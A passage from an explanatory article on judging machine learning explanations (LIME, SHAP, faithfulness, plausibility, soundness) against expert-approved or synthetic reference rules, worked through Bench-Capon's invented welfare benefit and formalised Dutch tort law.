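# Expert-approved and synthetic rules as ground truth for machine learning explanations

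## What is compared when an explanation is called correct

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. For instance, a model trained on past patients' symptoms and diagnoses can predict a diagnosis from a new patient's symptoms. Many models are too complex for anyone to see why they gave a particular output, so researchers have built tools that produce explanations. An explanation may be a rule, a set of important inputs, a passage of the input or free text, and it may be wrong.

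An evaluator can check an explanation by comparing it with reference rules, the rules the evaluator treats as the right reasons for a decision. Expert-approved rules are reference rules that domain experts wrote or accepted. Generating rules are reference rules that a program used to label synthetic data, so the evaluator knows the right answer to every case.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that proposed measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The group with the most references, 119, compares explanations with human annotations or with data built so that the important inputs are known in advance. The review lists this group under both agreement with what people expect and agreement with the model's true reasoning. An explanation can have either quality without the other, so a good score does not by itself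 show that it has both.

### Classifiers, explainers and feature attributions

A classifier is a model that outputs one of a fixed set of labels, such as "flu" and "not flu". *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) represents it as a function f that maps an input x = [x₁, …, x_D] to a predicted label. In practice, f usually computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Each x_j is a feature, which is one item of the input, such as a patient's age or one pixel of a scan.

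An explainer is a method for explaining the outputs of a separately built model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from a document, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a short linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses an idea from game theory to give each feature an importance value for one prediction.

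Both methods produce feature attributions, which are explanations that give each input a number for its importance to one output. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The attribution shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A simple way to get such numbers is to remove one feature and measure how far the model's score moves:

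e_j = f(x) − f(x without feature j)

If the score for flu drops from 0.9 to 0.6 without the headache, the headache gets 0.3.

An evaluator can't simply remove a feature, because a model that expects an age must receive some age. The evaluator might supply zero, the average age or another patient's age, and each choice can give a different result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between explainers to such choices. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A value of 1 would mean that two explanations ranked the features identically.) In their view, it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct until someone has defined "importance". They also treat attribution as narrower than explanation,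 which includes rules, examples and statements of what would have changed the outcome.

### A welfare benefit with six conditions

Early work on checking a model's reasons against known rules came from the field of AI and law. A legal decision needs a proper justification as well as the right outcome, because the people it affects can ask for the reasons and dispute them, whereas in image or speech recognition a correct answer is usually enough. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, cite the right to explanation in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as a current form of this demand for justification.

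A neural network is a model made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections, and the trained network's outputs come without reasons. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) asked whether examining a trained network could uncover an "acceptable rationale", where a rationale is the knowledge that justifies a decision, such as the rule applied.

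Bench-Capon invented a benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A real area of law would have made a poor test, because no one can judge whether the network's rationale is right if the area is not well understood. To receive the invented benefit, a claimant must meet six conditions, which use 12 inputs between them.

| Condition | What the claimant must satisfy | Inputs |
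|---|---|---|
| C1 | Is of pensionable age: 60 for a woman, 65 for a man | Age, sex |
| C2 | Paid contributions in at least four of the last five contribution years | Five yes/no inputs, one for each year |
| C3 | Is the patient's spouse | Spouse |
| C4 | Is not absent from the UK | Absent |
| C5 | Has capital of no more than £3,000 | Resources |
| C6 | Lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient | Distance, patient type |

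Steging and colleagues write the whole rule as a conjunction, which means that every condition must hold:

Eligible(x) ⇔ C1(x) ∧ C2(x) ∧ C3(x) ∧ C4(x) ∧ C5(x) ∧ C6(x)

Here ⇔ stands for "exactly when" and ∧ for "and". With ∨ for "or", the conditions on age and distance become:

C1(x) ⇔ (sex = female ∧ age ≥ 60) ∨ (sex = male ∧ age ≥ 65)

C6(x) ⇔ (patient type = in ∧ distance < 50) ∨ (patient type = out ∧ distance ≥ 50)

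C1 and C6 are the two conditions in which the effect of one input depends on another. In C1, sex matters only for claimants aged 60 to 64, because everyone younger fails and everyone older passes. In C6, patient type reverses the effect of distance. A claimant who lives 30 miles away qualifies if the patient is an in-patient and fails if the patient is an out-patient, so neither input alone predicts whether C6 holds. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues expected C6 to be the hardest of the six for a network to learn, followed by C1. C2 involves five inputs, but any four payments satisfy it, regardless of order.

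Exact rules also make small choices visible. The worded condition allows a claimant with exactly £3,000, while the published formula requires less than £3,000. Bench-Capon's list of conditions gives only "a certain distance", and the figure of 50 miles appears in the discussion of results. An evaluator who tests cases near these limits has to decide which version to use as the reference.

*Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, gives the example of an 84-year-old woman who visits her spouse, an out-patient, at a hospital 74 miles away. She has paid four of her five contributions, is in the UK and has £1,569. She meets all six conditions, and a network trained on 50,000 artificial cases correctly classified her as eligible. LIME and SHAP gave high importance to most of the inputs in the rules, but little to sex, distance and patient type. They also counted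 the one unpaid contribution against her.

The low value for sex is consistent with the rules, since a claimant of 84 is past both age limits. The low values for distance and patient type are not, because she would lose the benefit if she lived 30 miles away or if her spouse were an in-patient.

### Three comparisons

The reference rules, the model and the explanation are separate, and an evaluator can compare any two of them. The evaluator learns something different from each comparison.

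| Comparison | Name | Question in the welfare example |
|---|---|---|
| Model with reference rules | Soundness | Does the network decide claims by the six conditions? |
| Explanation with model | Faithfulness | If the explanation gives distance no weight, does the network really ignore distance? |
| Explanation with the reasons experts would give | Plausibility | Would an experienced benefits officer give the same reasons? |

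A model can be accurate without being sound, because it can reach the right answers by a shortcut that happens to work on the available cases. Bench-Capon's first networks classified about 99% of test cases correctly without taking proper account of two of the six conditions.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. An explanation can therefore be faithful even if that behaviour is not sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that the test should not rely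 on the correct answers to the task, because a faithful explainer must account for the model's mistakes as well.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that measures of faithfulness are indirect because nobody can observe a complex model's reasoning directly. One common measure deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's output changes. Different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

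Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. In work with expert-approved rules, those people are usually experts, and the rules represent their judgement. Rules used to generate labels don't need to reflect any expert's judgement. An evaluator can still compare an explanation with them in the same way, but agreement then shows only that the explanation matches the rules that produced the labels.

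Jacovi and Goldberg use criminal justice to show why the distinction matters. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on a prediction that the model made for quite different reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst outcome, worse than an explanation that looks odd and leads the judge to question it.

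Some authors write "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy" for faithfulness, and "persuasiveness" for plausibility. "Ground truth" is especially confusing because it has two meanings. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the label in the process that generated the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. The rules used to generate the data are ground truth in the first sense, but in the second sense only if the model has learned them.

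### Why a mismatch has two possible causes

An explanation describes a model, which may not follow the reference rules. When the explanation and the rules disagree, either the model's reasoning is wrong or the explainer has described it incorrectly.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. When it misclassified a husky as a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. A zoologist would not accept snow as a reason, so the explanation was implausible, but it described the classifier accurately. It was also useful, since 10 of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning trusted the classifier before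 they saw explanations and 3 did afterwards.

An explainer can also fail on a model that works as it should. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a model with a single feature:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. Some explainers measure importance by the gradient, the slope of the output at a given input. The slope at x = 2 is zero, so such an explainer gives x an importance of zero, even though x is the only feature and accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1. Age limits can cause the same problem. One year more or less makes no difference for a claimant of 84, so a gradient-based explainer might give age no importance even if the network had learned the age condition perfectly.

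Agreement between an explanation and the rules is ambiguous too, because two errors can cancel out. Suppose a network does not use distance or patient type, but a faulty explanation method marks both as important. The explanation then matches the rules, even though the network is unsound and the explanation is unfaithful. This could happen with a system that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, in which a separate component writes the explanations after training on explanations written by people. It learns to produce the reasons people expect, which may not be the factors that determined the model's output.

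A match can also mislead when the explainer has made no obvious error, because a feature attribution can identify the right inputs without showing that the model combines them wrongly. Steging and colleagues averaged SHAP values over 500 cases for the network that had classified the 84-year-old woman. Distance and patient type now came out as important, as they are in the rules, but separate tests showed that the network had not learned how the two inputs work together.

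In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) describes the underlying difficulty, which arises when an explanation scores badly and the evaluator cannot tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault. This blame problem affects comparisons with the rules that generated the data, because the model may not have learned them, and comparisons with human reference explanations, because a model may solve the task by a different logic from people. Sundararajan and colleagues had encountered the same problem when they looked for a way to test attribution methods. They also found another possible cause of bad scores in tests that alter the input. An image with pixels changed at random may look like nothing in the training data, and the model's score may fall for that reason alone.

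Settling one of the other comparisons separately can help show whether a mismatch comes from the explainer or the model. A mismatch is evidence against the explainer if tests show that the model follows the rules, and against the model if there is good evidence that the explanation is faithful. For the woman of 84, Steging and colleagues had test results showing that the network handled the distance condition badly, so they could attribute the low values for distance and patient type to the network. The LIME and SHAP charts alone would not have supported that conclusion.

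Akhavan Rahnama prefers to avoid the problem by testing explainers on models simple enough to read, where the true importance of each feature comes from the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues had run such a test on classifiers that used at most ten words per text, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered. Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges, however, that an explainer that succeeds on a simple model may still fail on the complex models people need it for.

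## Deciding what makes an explanation acceptable

Before comparing explanations with reference rules, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a good explanation. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found no clear consensus on this in *Evaluating Explainability*. They think this is partly because people want explanations for different purposes. A developer wants to find and repair a model's faults, while a doctor wants to know whether to rely on its output. An explanation that suits one may be useless to the other, so the evaluator needs to state a standard in advance.

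### Four standards and the people they serve

A hypothetical woman of 70 claims Bench-Capon's invented benefit while her husband is an in-patient at a hospital 74 miles from her home. She has paid four of her five contributions, which is enough. She meets every condition except C6, which requires the spouse of an in-patient to live less than 50 miles away, so the correct decision is to refuse her claim.

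Suppose a network refuses every claimant with an unpaid contribution and ignores distance and patient type. It correctly refuses this claim. One explainer gives the unpaid contribution as the reason, and another gives the distance and patient type. Which explanation is acceptable depends on the standard used to judge them.

| Standard | "One contribution is unpaid" | "Her husband is an in-patient and she lives 74 miles away" |
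|---|---|---|
| Faithful: true of the model | Pass | Fail |
| Sound: the model decided by the rules | Fail | Fail |
| Plausible: convincing to a benefits officer | Fail | Pass |
| Sufficient: an officer could reach the decision from it alone | Fail | Pass |

Faithful explanations help a developer find faults. The explanation about the contribution shows that the network handles C2 wrongly, and the developer can then add training cases with one unpaid year. The explanation about distance would hide the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be completely faithful, because it approximates the model and so leaves something out. They would rather measure how faithful an explainer is on a particular task or kind of input, and ask whether that is enough for the purpose.

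Soundness matters to courts, and to claimants or patients who are owed a justification. The explanation about distance gives a valid legal reason for this refusal. But the network would also refuse a woman with the same contributions whose husband was an out-patient, even though she would be entitled to the money. An evaluator who cares about soundness therefore needs evidence about the model as well as the explanation. PEIRS, an early decision-support system for chemical pathology, explained each conclusion by listing the rules it had applied, which a pathologist could read and correct. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, report that PEIRS's conclusion and explanation were both right in about 92% of cases.

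Plausibility is useful to an expert who must decide whether to act on a model's output. Lago and colleagues give the example of a heatmap, an image coloured to show which regions influenced a model. For a diagnosis of pneumonia, a plausible heatmap highlights the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. The radiologist can make this comparison without knowing how the model works.

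Whether an explanation is acceptable depends on who judges it. *Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)* (Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo, 2022) proposes recording the verdicts of experts and novices separately. An explanation is "generalized" if both accept it, "specialized" if only the expert does, "invalid" if only the novice does and "false" if neither does. The refused claimant might well accept that a missing contribution cost her the benefit. A benefits officer would know that it didn't, which makes the explanation "invalid" in this scheme, and a survey of claimants alone would miss the error.

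A sufficient explanation lets an expert sign or defend a decision without repeating the whole assessment. One failed condition is enough to explain a refusal, but an explanation of an award has to cover all six conditions, so an evaluator should expect it to be longer. A copy of the whole claim form would always be sufficient, so the standard also needs a limit on length. Kotonya and Toni (2024) offer one in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, where they define a non-redundant explanation as one that no longer justifies the prediction if any statement is removed.

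Forward simulation is a similar-looking test, but as Jacovi and Goldberg describe it, it measures how well people can predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. A good explanation helps them predict the model's mistakes too. An officer who decides by the rules, however, should reach the correct decision even when the model did not.

### The dispute over plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility in 2020. They complained that many researchers confused the two and that most did not say which one they were evaluating. They also warned against treating helpfulness as evidence of faithfulness. For example, a system could highlight random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights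 had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, but a system designed to be plausible is designed to persuade them that it was correct. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still divides the evaluation of explanations into plausibility and faithfulness.

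Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, go further and recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explainers. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The practice is common, and they cite a review of 312 papers that introduced explainers between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than used any of the other 11 criteria.

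The usual calculation compares two sets of important features:

plausibility = similarity(features in the explanation, features chosen by people)

The model does not appear in this formula. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection, arguing that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model and that the model's actual mechanism may not look plausible.

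Jin and colleagues assume for most of their argument that the explainer is already reasonably faithful, so their case does not depend on bad explainers. They point out that people and machines decide differently, so human reasons are not a proper target for an account of how a model made its predictions, even though human labels are a proper target for the predictions themselves. Some wrong predictions will come with convincing explanations, which they call misleading explanations. Choosing the explainer with the highest plausibility score makes these more likely. Users then accept errors they might have caught, and may lose trust in the whole system. Jin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 47 law students, whose trust in an unfair model for bail decisions rose when they saw explanations that concealed the unfairness.

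The case for plausibility is that users need explanations they can check. A doctor cannot inspect a neural network but can compare its explanations with medical knowledge. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) lists plausibility as a clinical requirement because users judge a model's explanations to verify its decisions and look for errors. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible and intelligible to be useful. Jin and colleagues reply that a plausible explanation is only one way to make a decision understandable.

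Separating the task of checking a decision from that of ranking explainers resolves much of this disagreement. An implausible explanation is a useful warning for a doctor checking one decision, just as LIME's highlighting of snow was a useful sign that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. An evaluator who ranked explainers by plausibility would mark LIME down for highlighting the snow and prefer an explainer that highlighted the husky's face.

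Users benefit when explanations look convincing for correct decisions and unconvincing for wrong ones. Jin and colleagues suggest measuring this by testing how well plausibility tracks the quality of the model's decisions. This is a better standard than plausibility alone, but the imaginary system that highlights punctuation would pass it, so evaluators still have to test faithfulness separately.

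### What two frameworks do with the references

The online version of the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, hosted by the German research centre DFKI, assigns different aims to synthetic and human-annotated references. Comparing explanations with a reference tests faithfulness if the process that generated the data determines a unique reason for each label, and plausibility if people supplied the reasons. Lawyers, for example, have rejected rationales that were faithful to a model, so a low score from them would be weak evidence about the explainer's accuracy.

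According to DFKI, both comparisons assume that a model with accurate predictions uses the intended reasons. Bench-Capon's networks, which were accurate but unsound, show that this assumption can be wrong. DFKI also notes that synthetic data do not always determine a unique reason. For example, a claimant who is too young and has too much capital could be refused on either ground. An evaluator who accepts only one of these reasons will mark some faithful explanations as wrong.

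Lago and colleagues make plausibility one of four criteria for explanations in medical devices:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the explanation stay similar when the input changes slightly? |
| Plausibility | Does it agree with the reference, such as a radiologist's annotation? |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | Does it reflect how the model produced its output? |
| Usefulness | Does it help a medical professional do the task better or faster? |

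They tried the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion in a known position. A neural network looked for lesions, and two methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, produced heatmaps of its decisions. Eigen CAM summarises the main patterns of activity inside the network. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network to measure how much each contributed. Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesion positions better and scored higher for fidelity. The heatmaps changed noticeably with the radiation dose and the rotation of the image, although the model's accuracy remained stable.

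Lago and colleagues treat agreement with the lesion's position as a measure of plausibility, whereas DFKI would treat agreement with a synthetic reference as a measure of faithfulness if the reference determined a unique reason. The lesion's position is both where a radiologist should look and what determines the correct label. It doesn't show whether the network used that part of the image, so an evaluator should not infer a test's aim from the type of data alone.

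The order of the criteria also matters. Lago and colleagues test consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and leave usefulness until last because it requires a study with medical professionals. This order saves the experts' time, but it could hide a classifier's flaws from its developer. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. A heatmap that highlighted this information would be faithful but implausible, so a strict filter would discard it before anyone tested its fidelity. The framework is meant for clinicians and other end users, and a developer would do better to test fidelity before plausibility.

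The framework does not set thresholds for acceptable explanations. Lago and colleagues say evaluators must define and justify them for each application, since one application may require high consistency and another high fidelity.

### Asking experts what they want

An evaluator can also ask the experts which qualities the standard should include. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) did this for health care in *Explainable AI*, which the journal *AI and Ethics* published in 2025. They thought that definitions of a good explanation were still ad hoc. They used a literature review and a two-round Delphi study to produce a definition of an explanation in health AI and a list of the attributes of a good one. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.

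A Delphi study can establish which attributes experts agree an explanation should have. Showing that explanations with those attributes improve diagnosis or treatment would take a trial of the kind that Lago and colleagues reserve for assessing usefulness.

Experts may also disagree about whether an explanation should contain only what the model used. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports interviews about explanations written by generative AI. One expert distinguished false statements from correct ones that had played no part in the classification. Another worried that users would no longer know where the information came from. A correct addition may help a doctor understand the patient's condition, but it is not faithful to the model, so the evaluator should decide beforehand whether to allow it.

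### An explanation that can answer every attack

"Acceptable" has a formal meaning in the study of argumentation, where researchers represent a debate as a set of arguments and the conflicts between them. Kotonya and Toni adapt this meaning to automated fact verification, in which a model predicts whether a claim is true and gives reasons.

In their scheme, an argument has premises and a conclusion. Argument b attacks argument a if b's conclusion contradicts a's conclusion or one of a's premises. An explanation consists of a set of arguments, A, together with a list of which arguments attack or support which others. The refusal of the 70-year-old woman might come with these three:

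| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| a | Her husband is an in-patient, and she lives 74 miles from the hospital. | Her claim fails. |
| b | The file contains her husband's discharge letter. | Her husband is now an out-patient. |
| c | The hospital number on the letter belongs to someone else. | The letter is not her husband's. |

Argument b attacks a by contradicting the premise that the husband is an in-patient. Argument c attacks b by contradicting the premise that the letter is his.

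To apply the definition, the evaluator looks for a set of arguments A′ within A that includes every argument for the model's prediction. It may include other arguments too. The set defends itself if it contains an answer to every attack on its members:

for every aᵢ in A′ and every aⱼ in A that attacks aᵢ, some aₖ in A′ attacks aⱼ

The only argument for refusal here is a, and b attacks it. The set {a, c} defends itself because c attacks b and nothing attacks c. Without c, a would have no defence against b.

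The last step takes account of the model's confidence. If the model is confident, an acceptable explanation must contain a set that defends itself. If the model is not confident, an acceptable explanation must leave some attack unanswered, because it should show why the prediction is doubtful. The explanation with all three arguments is therefore acceptable for a confident refusal, and the explanation with only a and b is acceptable for an uncertain one. (The formula that Kotonya and Toni print for confident predictions requires that no such set exist. Their explanation in words and their examples require the opposite, so this is probably a misprint.)

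Attacks on premises are the main test of whether an explanation is acceptable, because arguments with contradictory conclusions attack each other automatically. For example, any argument for refusal counters any argument for an award.

The definition covers only the structure of a debate and its fit with the model's confidence. An explanation can therefore meet it even if the hospital number does not belong to someone else, 50 miles is the wrong limit or the network did not use distance at all. An evaluator with reference rules can partly fill this gap by requiring each step from premises to conclusion to follow one of the rules. Kotonya and Toni present no experiments, so it is unknown whether people find explanations that meet the definition more useful.

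### When decisions match and explanations agree

Baskar and colleagues model an exchange between two agents, each of which can make a prediction and explain it. An agent may be a person or a machine. A function called MATCH determines whether their two predictions are the same, and AGREE determines whether their explanations are. The agent that receives a message then has four possible responses:

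- If the predictions match and the explanations agree, it ratifies the message.
- If only one of the two conditions holds, it tries to revise its own view. It replies "revise" if the revision brings both its prediction and its explanation into line with the message, and "refute" if not.
- If neither condition holds, it rejects the message.

Suppose a network refuses the woman of 70 and a benefits officer reviews the refusal by applying the six conditions. The woman clearly meets five of them, so the officer's decision depends on the sixth, which concerns distance and patient type. Her husband may be an in-patient or an out-patient, and the network's explanation may list the right inputs or the wrong one. Explanations count as agreeing if they list the same inputs.

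| Her husband | Officer's decision | Inputs in the network's explanation | Match? | Agree? | Officer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient | Refuse | Distance, patient type | Yes | Yes | Ratify |
| In-patient | Refuse | Unpaid contribution | Yes | No | Refute or revise |
| Out-patient | Award | Distance, patient type | No | Yes | Refute or revise |
| Out-patient | Award | Unpaid contribution | No | No | Reject |

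An officer who treats the rules as settled has no reason to revise them, so in practice both middle cases lead to a refutation, but the failures are different. When the husband is an in-patient and the explanation names the contribution, the decision is right for the wrong reason and would count as a success in an accuracy test. When he is an out-patient and the explanation names distance and patient type, the network may be using the right inputs in the wrong way, for example by applying the in-patient limit to everyone.

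This second failure can occur only because AGREE compares lists of inputs. If the explanations had to be complete and equivalent rules, they would give the same decision on the same facts. Baskar and colleagues leave the definitions of both functions open and say that AGREE may be hard to define for explanations in ordinary language. Whether an explanation passes can therefore depend on how the evaluator defines agreement.

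Baskar and colleagues applied their scheme to a radiologist's comments on 30 chest X-rays that a machine had classified as Covid-19 or not. The radiologist considered 21 of the predictions correct but found the explanation sufficient in only 17 of those cases. Baskar and colleagues counted these 17 as ratified, 11 as refuted and 2 as rejected. In three of the 11 refuted cases, the prediction was wrong and the explanation was incomplete. These three would have been rejected if an incomplete explanation counted as disagreement, so the scheme needs a rule for partial agreement.

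The scheme was designed to detect whether two agents understand each other. An officer and a network that share a mistake would ratify each other's decisions, but comparing both with the reference rules would reveal it.

### Writing the standard down

An evaluator who chooses the standard after seeing the scores can pick one that a favoured explainer happens to meet. To prevent this, the evaluator can write down the following points before computing any score.

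1. **The user and the task.** Say who will read the explanation and what they will do with it. "Officers will use it to check refusals" is specific enough to guide the other choices, and "it will increase trust" is not.
2. **The property.** Choose faithfulness, soundness, plausibility, sufficiency or a combination. For a combination, say whether an explanation must have every property and in what order the tests will run.
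3. **The reference.** Identify the exact version of the rules and who approved it, or the program that generated the labels. Settle borderline cases, such as a claimant with exactly £3,000.
4. **Agreement.** Decide whether an explanation must name the same inputs, give them the same direction of effect or state the same rule. Decide how to score partial agreement and cases with several valid reasons.
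5. **The cases.** Say whether wrong and uncertain predictions count. DFKI cites a recommendation to score only correct and sufficiently confident predictions, which keeps the model's errors from affecting the explainer's score. It also leaves out every misleading explanation, so an evaluator who follows it should report the wrong predictions separately.
6. **The pass mark.** Set the required score and give a reason for it, such as the number of bad explanations that officers could catch by hand.

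For the welfare network, the resulting standard might read: "The test cases are refused claimants who fail exactly one condition. An explanation is acceptable if it names the inputs that caused the failure and no others, and if changing those inputs so that the claimant meets the condition also changes the network's decision. At least 95% of explanations must be acceptable." Both explanations of the 70-year-old woman's refusal fail this standard, because the first names a contribution she did not need and the second names a distance the network does not use.

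## Getting reference rules from experts and written sources

An evaluator who has written down a standard still needs the reference rules it names. Experts may already have put these rules into a statute or guideline. If not, the evaluator has to get them from experts directly. The table lists four ways to get the rules, roughly in order of how much work each requires from experts.

| Route | What the experts do | Worked case |
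|---|---|---|
| Formalise a written rule | Check that a formula means the same as the text | Two articles of Dutch tort law |
| Explain a learner's mistakes | Give reasons for a few cases that a program gets wrong | Six claims for Bench-Capon's welfare benefit |
| Rate machine-found rules | Judge every rule on a list | 126 rules about deaths in intensive care |
| Build a structure | Help divide a broad question into narrow ones, over several drafts | The right to a fair trial |

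### Turning a written rule into a formula

Tort law determines when people must repair damage they cause to others. Steging and colleagues formalised articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, which they also print in English. Under article 6:162, people who commit an unlawful act must repair the resulting damage if they are answerable for the act (imputability). An act is unlawful if it violates a right, a statutory duty or an unwritten rule of proper social conduct, unless there is a justification for it. People are answerable if they were at fault, or if they are responsible by law or common opinion. Article 6:163 removes the duty to repair if the violated norm is not meant to prevent that kind of damage.

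The formula has ten yes/no inputs and five conditions, and a duty to repair exists only if all five conditions hold. (The sign ¬ stands for "not".)

| Condition | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | The act caused the damage | 6:162(1) |
| c2 | Fault ∨ responsible by law ∨ responsible by common opinion | 6:162(3) |
| c3 | Unwritten rule violated ∨ (statute violated ∧ ¬justified) ∨ (right violated ∧ ¬justified) | 6:162(2) |
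| c4 | There is damage | 6:162(1) |
| c5 | ¬(statute violated ∧ ¬statute has the purpose of preventing this damage) | 6:163 |

This route needs little expert time because legislators have already written the rules. Ten yes/no inputs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, so an evaluator can list every case with its verdict. But whoever translates the law into a formula can introduce mistakes.

### Checking the formula against its source

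Testing values just below, at and just above every limit is a simple way to find errors in the rules. In the welfare rules, the text accepts a claimant with exactly £3,000, but the formula, ¬(resources ≥ 3,000), refuses them. The formula should be ¬(resources > 3,000). *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) had earlier stated the condition correctly, refusing only claimants with capital above 3,000. A random test set will rarely reveal the error because it affects only one of the 10,001 possible amounts in the data.

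The version that Možina and colleagues used also sets the distance limit at 750 miles instead of 50, so the evaluator has to say which version they used.

A second check is to trace each condition back to a paragraph of the source, as in the last column of the table above. Steging and colleagues label c2 "unlawfulness" and c3 "imputability", which is the wrong way round. Article 6:162(2) defines unlawful acts by the norms they violate, which is c3, and article 6:162(3) deals with imputability, which is c2.

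The sizes of two test sets show whether the data have the same fault. Steging and colleagues describe a set called "Unlawfulness" with 168 cases, 66.7% of them with a duty to repair, and a set called "Imputability" with 128 cases, 87.5% of them with a duty. In each set, only one condition can fail. The formula determines how many cases each set should contain:

- Causation and damage must both be "yes", which is possible in one way.
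- The three inputs to c2 have 2³ = 8 combinations. Seven satisfy c2, because only three "no" answers fail it.
- The other five inputs have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. In eight of them, someone violated a statute that does not have the purpose of preventing this damage, so c5 fails. That leaves 24.
- Of those 24 combinations, 16 satisfy c3. They comprise 10 of the 16 combinations without a statutory violation and 6 of the 8 with one.

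| Condition that can fail | Cases | Cases with a duty to repair | Set with these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| c2: fault, law or common opinion | 8 × 16 = 128 | 7 × 16 = 112 (87.5%) | Imputability |
| c3: violated norms | 7 × 24 = 168 | 7 × 16 = 112 (66.7%) | Unlawfulness |

The test sets therefore have the correct legal names, and only the labels beside the formulas are wrong. A reader who relied on those labels would think a low score on the Unlawfulness set meant that a model had failed to learn about fault, when the set tests violated norms.

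Another difference is that a ground of justification excuses all three kinds of unlawful act in the article, but in the formula it does not excuse the violation of an unwritten rule. This may be deliberate, since justified conduct might not count as improper. But if the formula's exception covered all three kinds, 42 of the 112 cases with a duty to repair would no longer have one.

An evaluator can also look for verdicts that seem odd. Under the formula, someone who violates a right without justification may have to repair the damage, but not if they also violated a statute with an unrelated purpose. In 35 of the 1,024 cases, the person has no duty to repair but would have one if they had not violated the statute. A lawyer should decide whether article 6:163 is meant to work this way.

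Researchers still use the tort law and welfare benefit domains. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025) used datasets from both to test a system that derives legal rules, so an uncorrected error could affect new work.

### Asking an expert to explain a learner's mistakes

Experts may find it easier to say why one claim failed than to state a complete rule. Možina and colleagues rely on this in argument-based machine learning, in which an expert explains a few examples and a program learns rules consistent with those explanations.

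Their program extends CN2, a method that learns "if … then" rules from examples. Suppose a bank gives credit to a customer who is blond and rich, and the expert says her wealth was the reason. The rule "if blond, approve" fits her case, but the program must find a rule that includes wealth. It could still choose "if blond and rich, approve", because an expert's reason limits the possible rules but may leave more than one.

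The program chooses which cases the expert should explain. It repeatedly learns rules from 70% of its training cases and tests them on the rest, then selects the case it misclassifies most often. After the expert explains that case, the program learns new rules and repeats the process until it finds no more misclassified cases.

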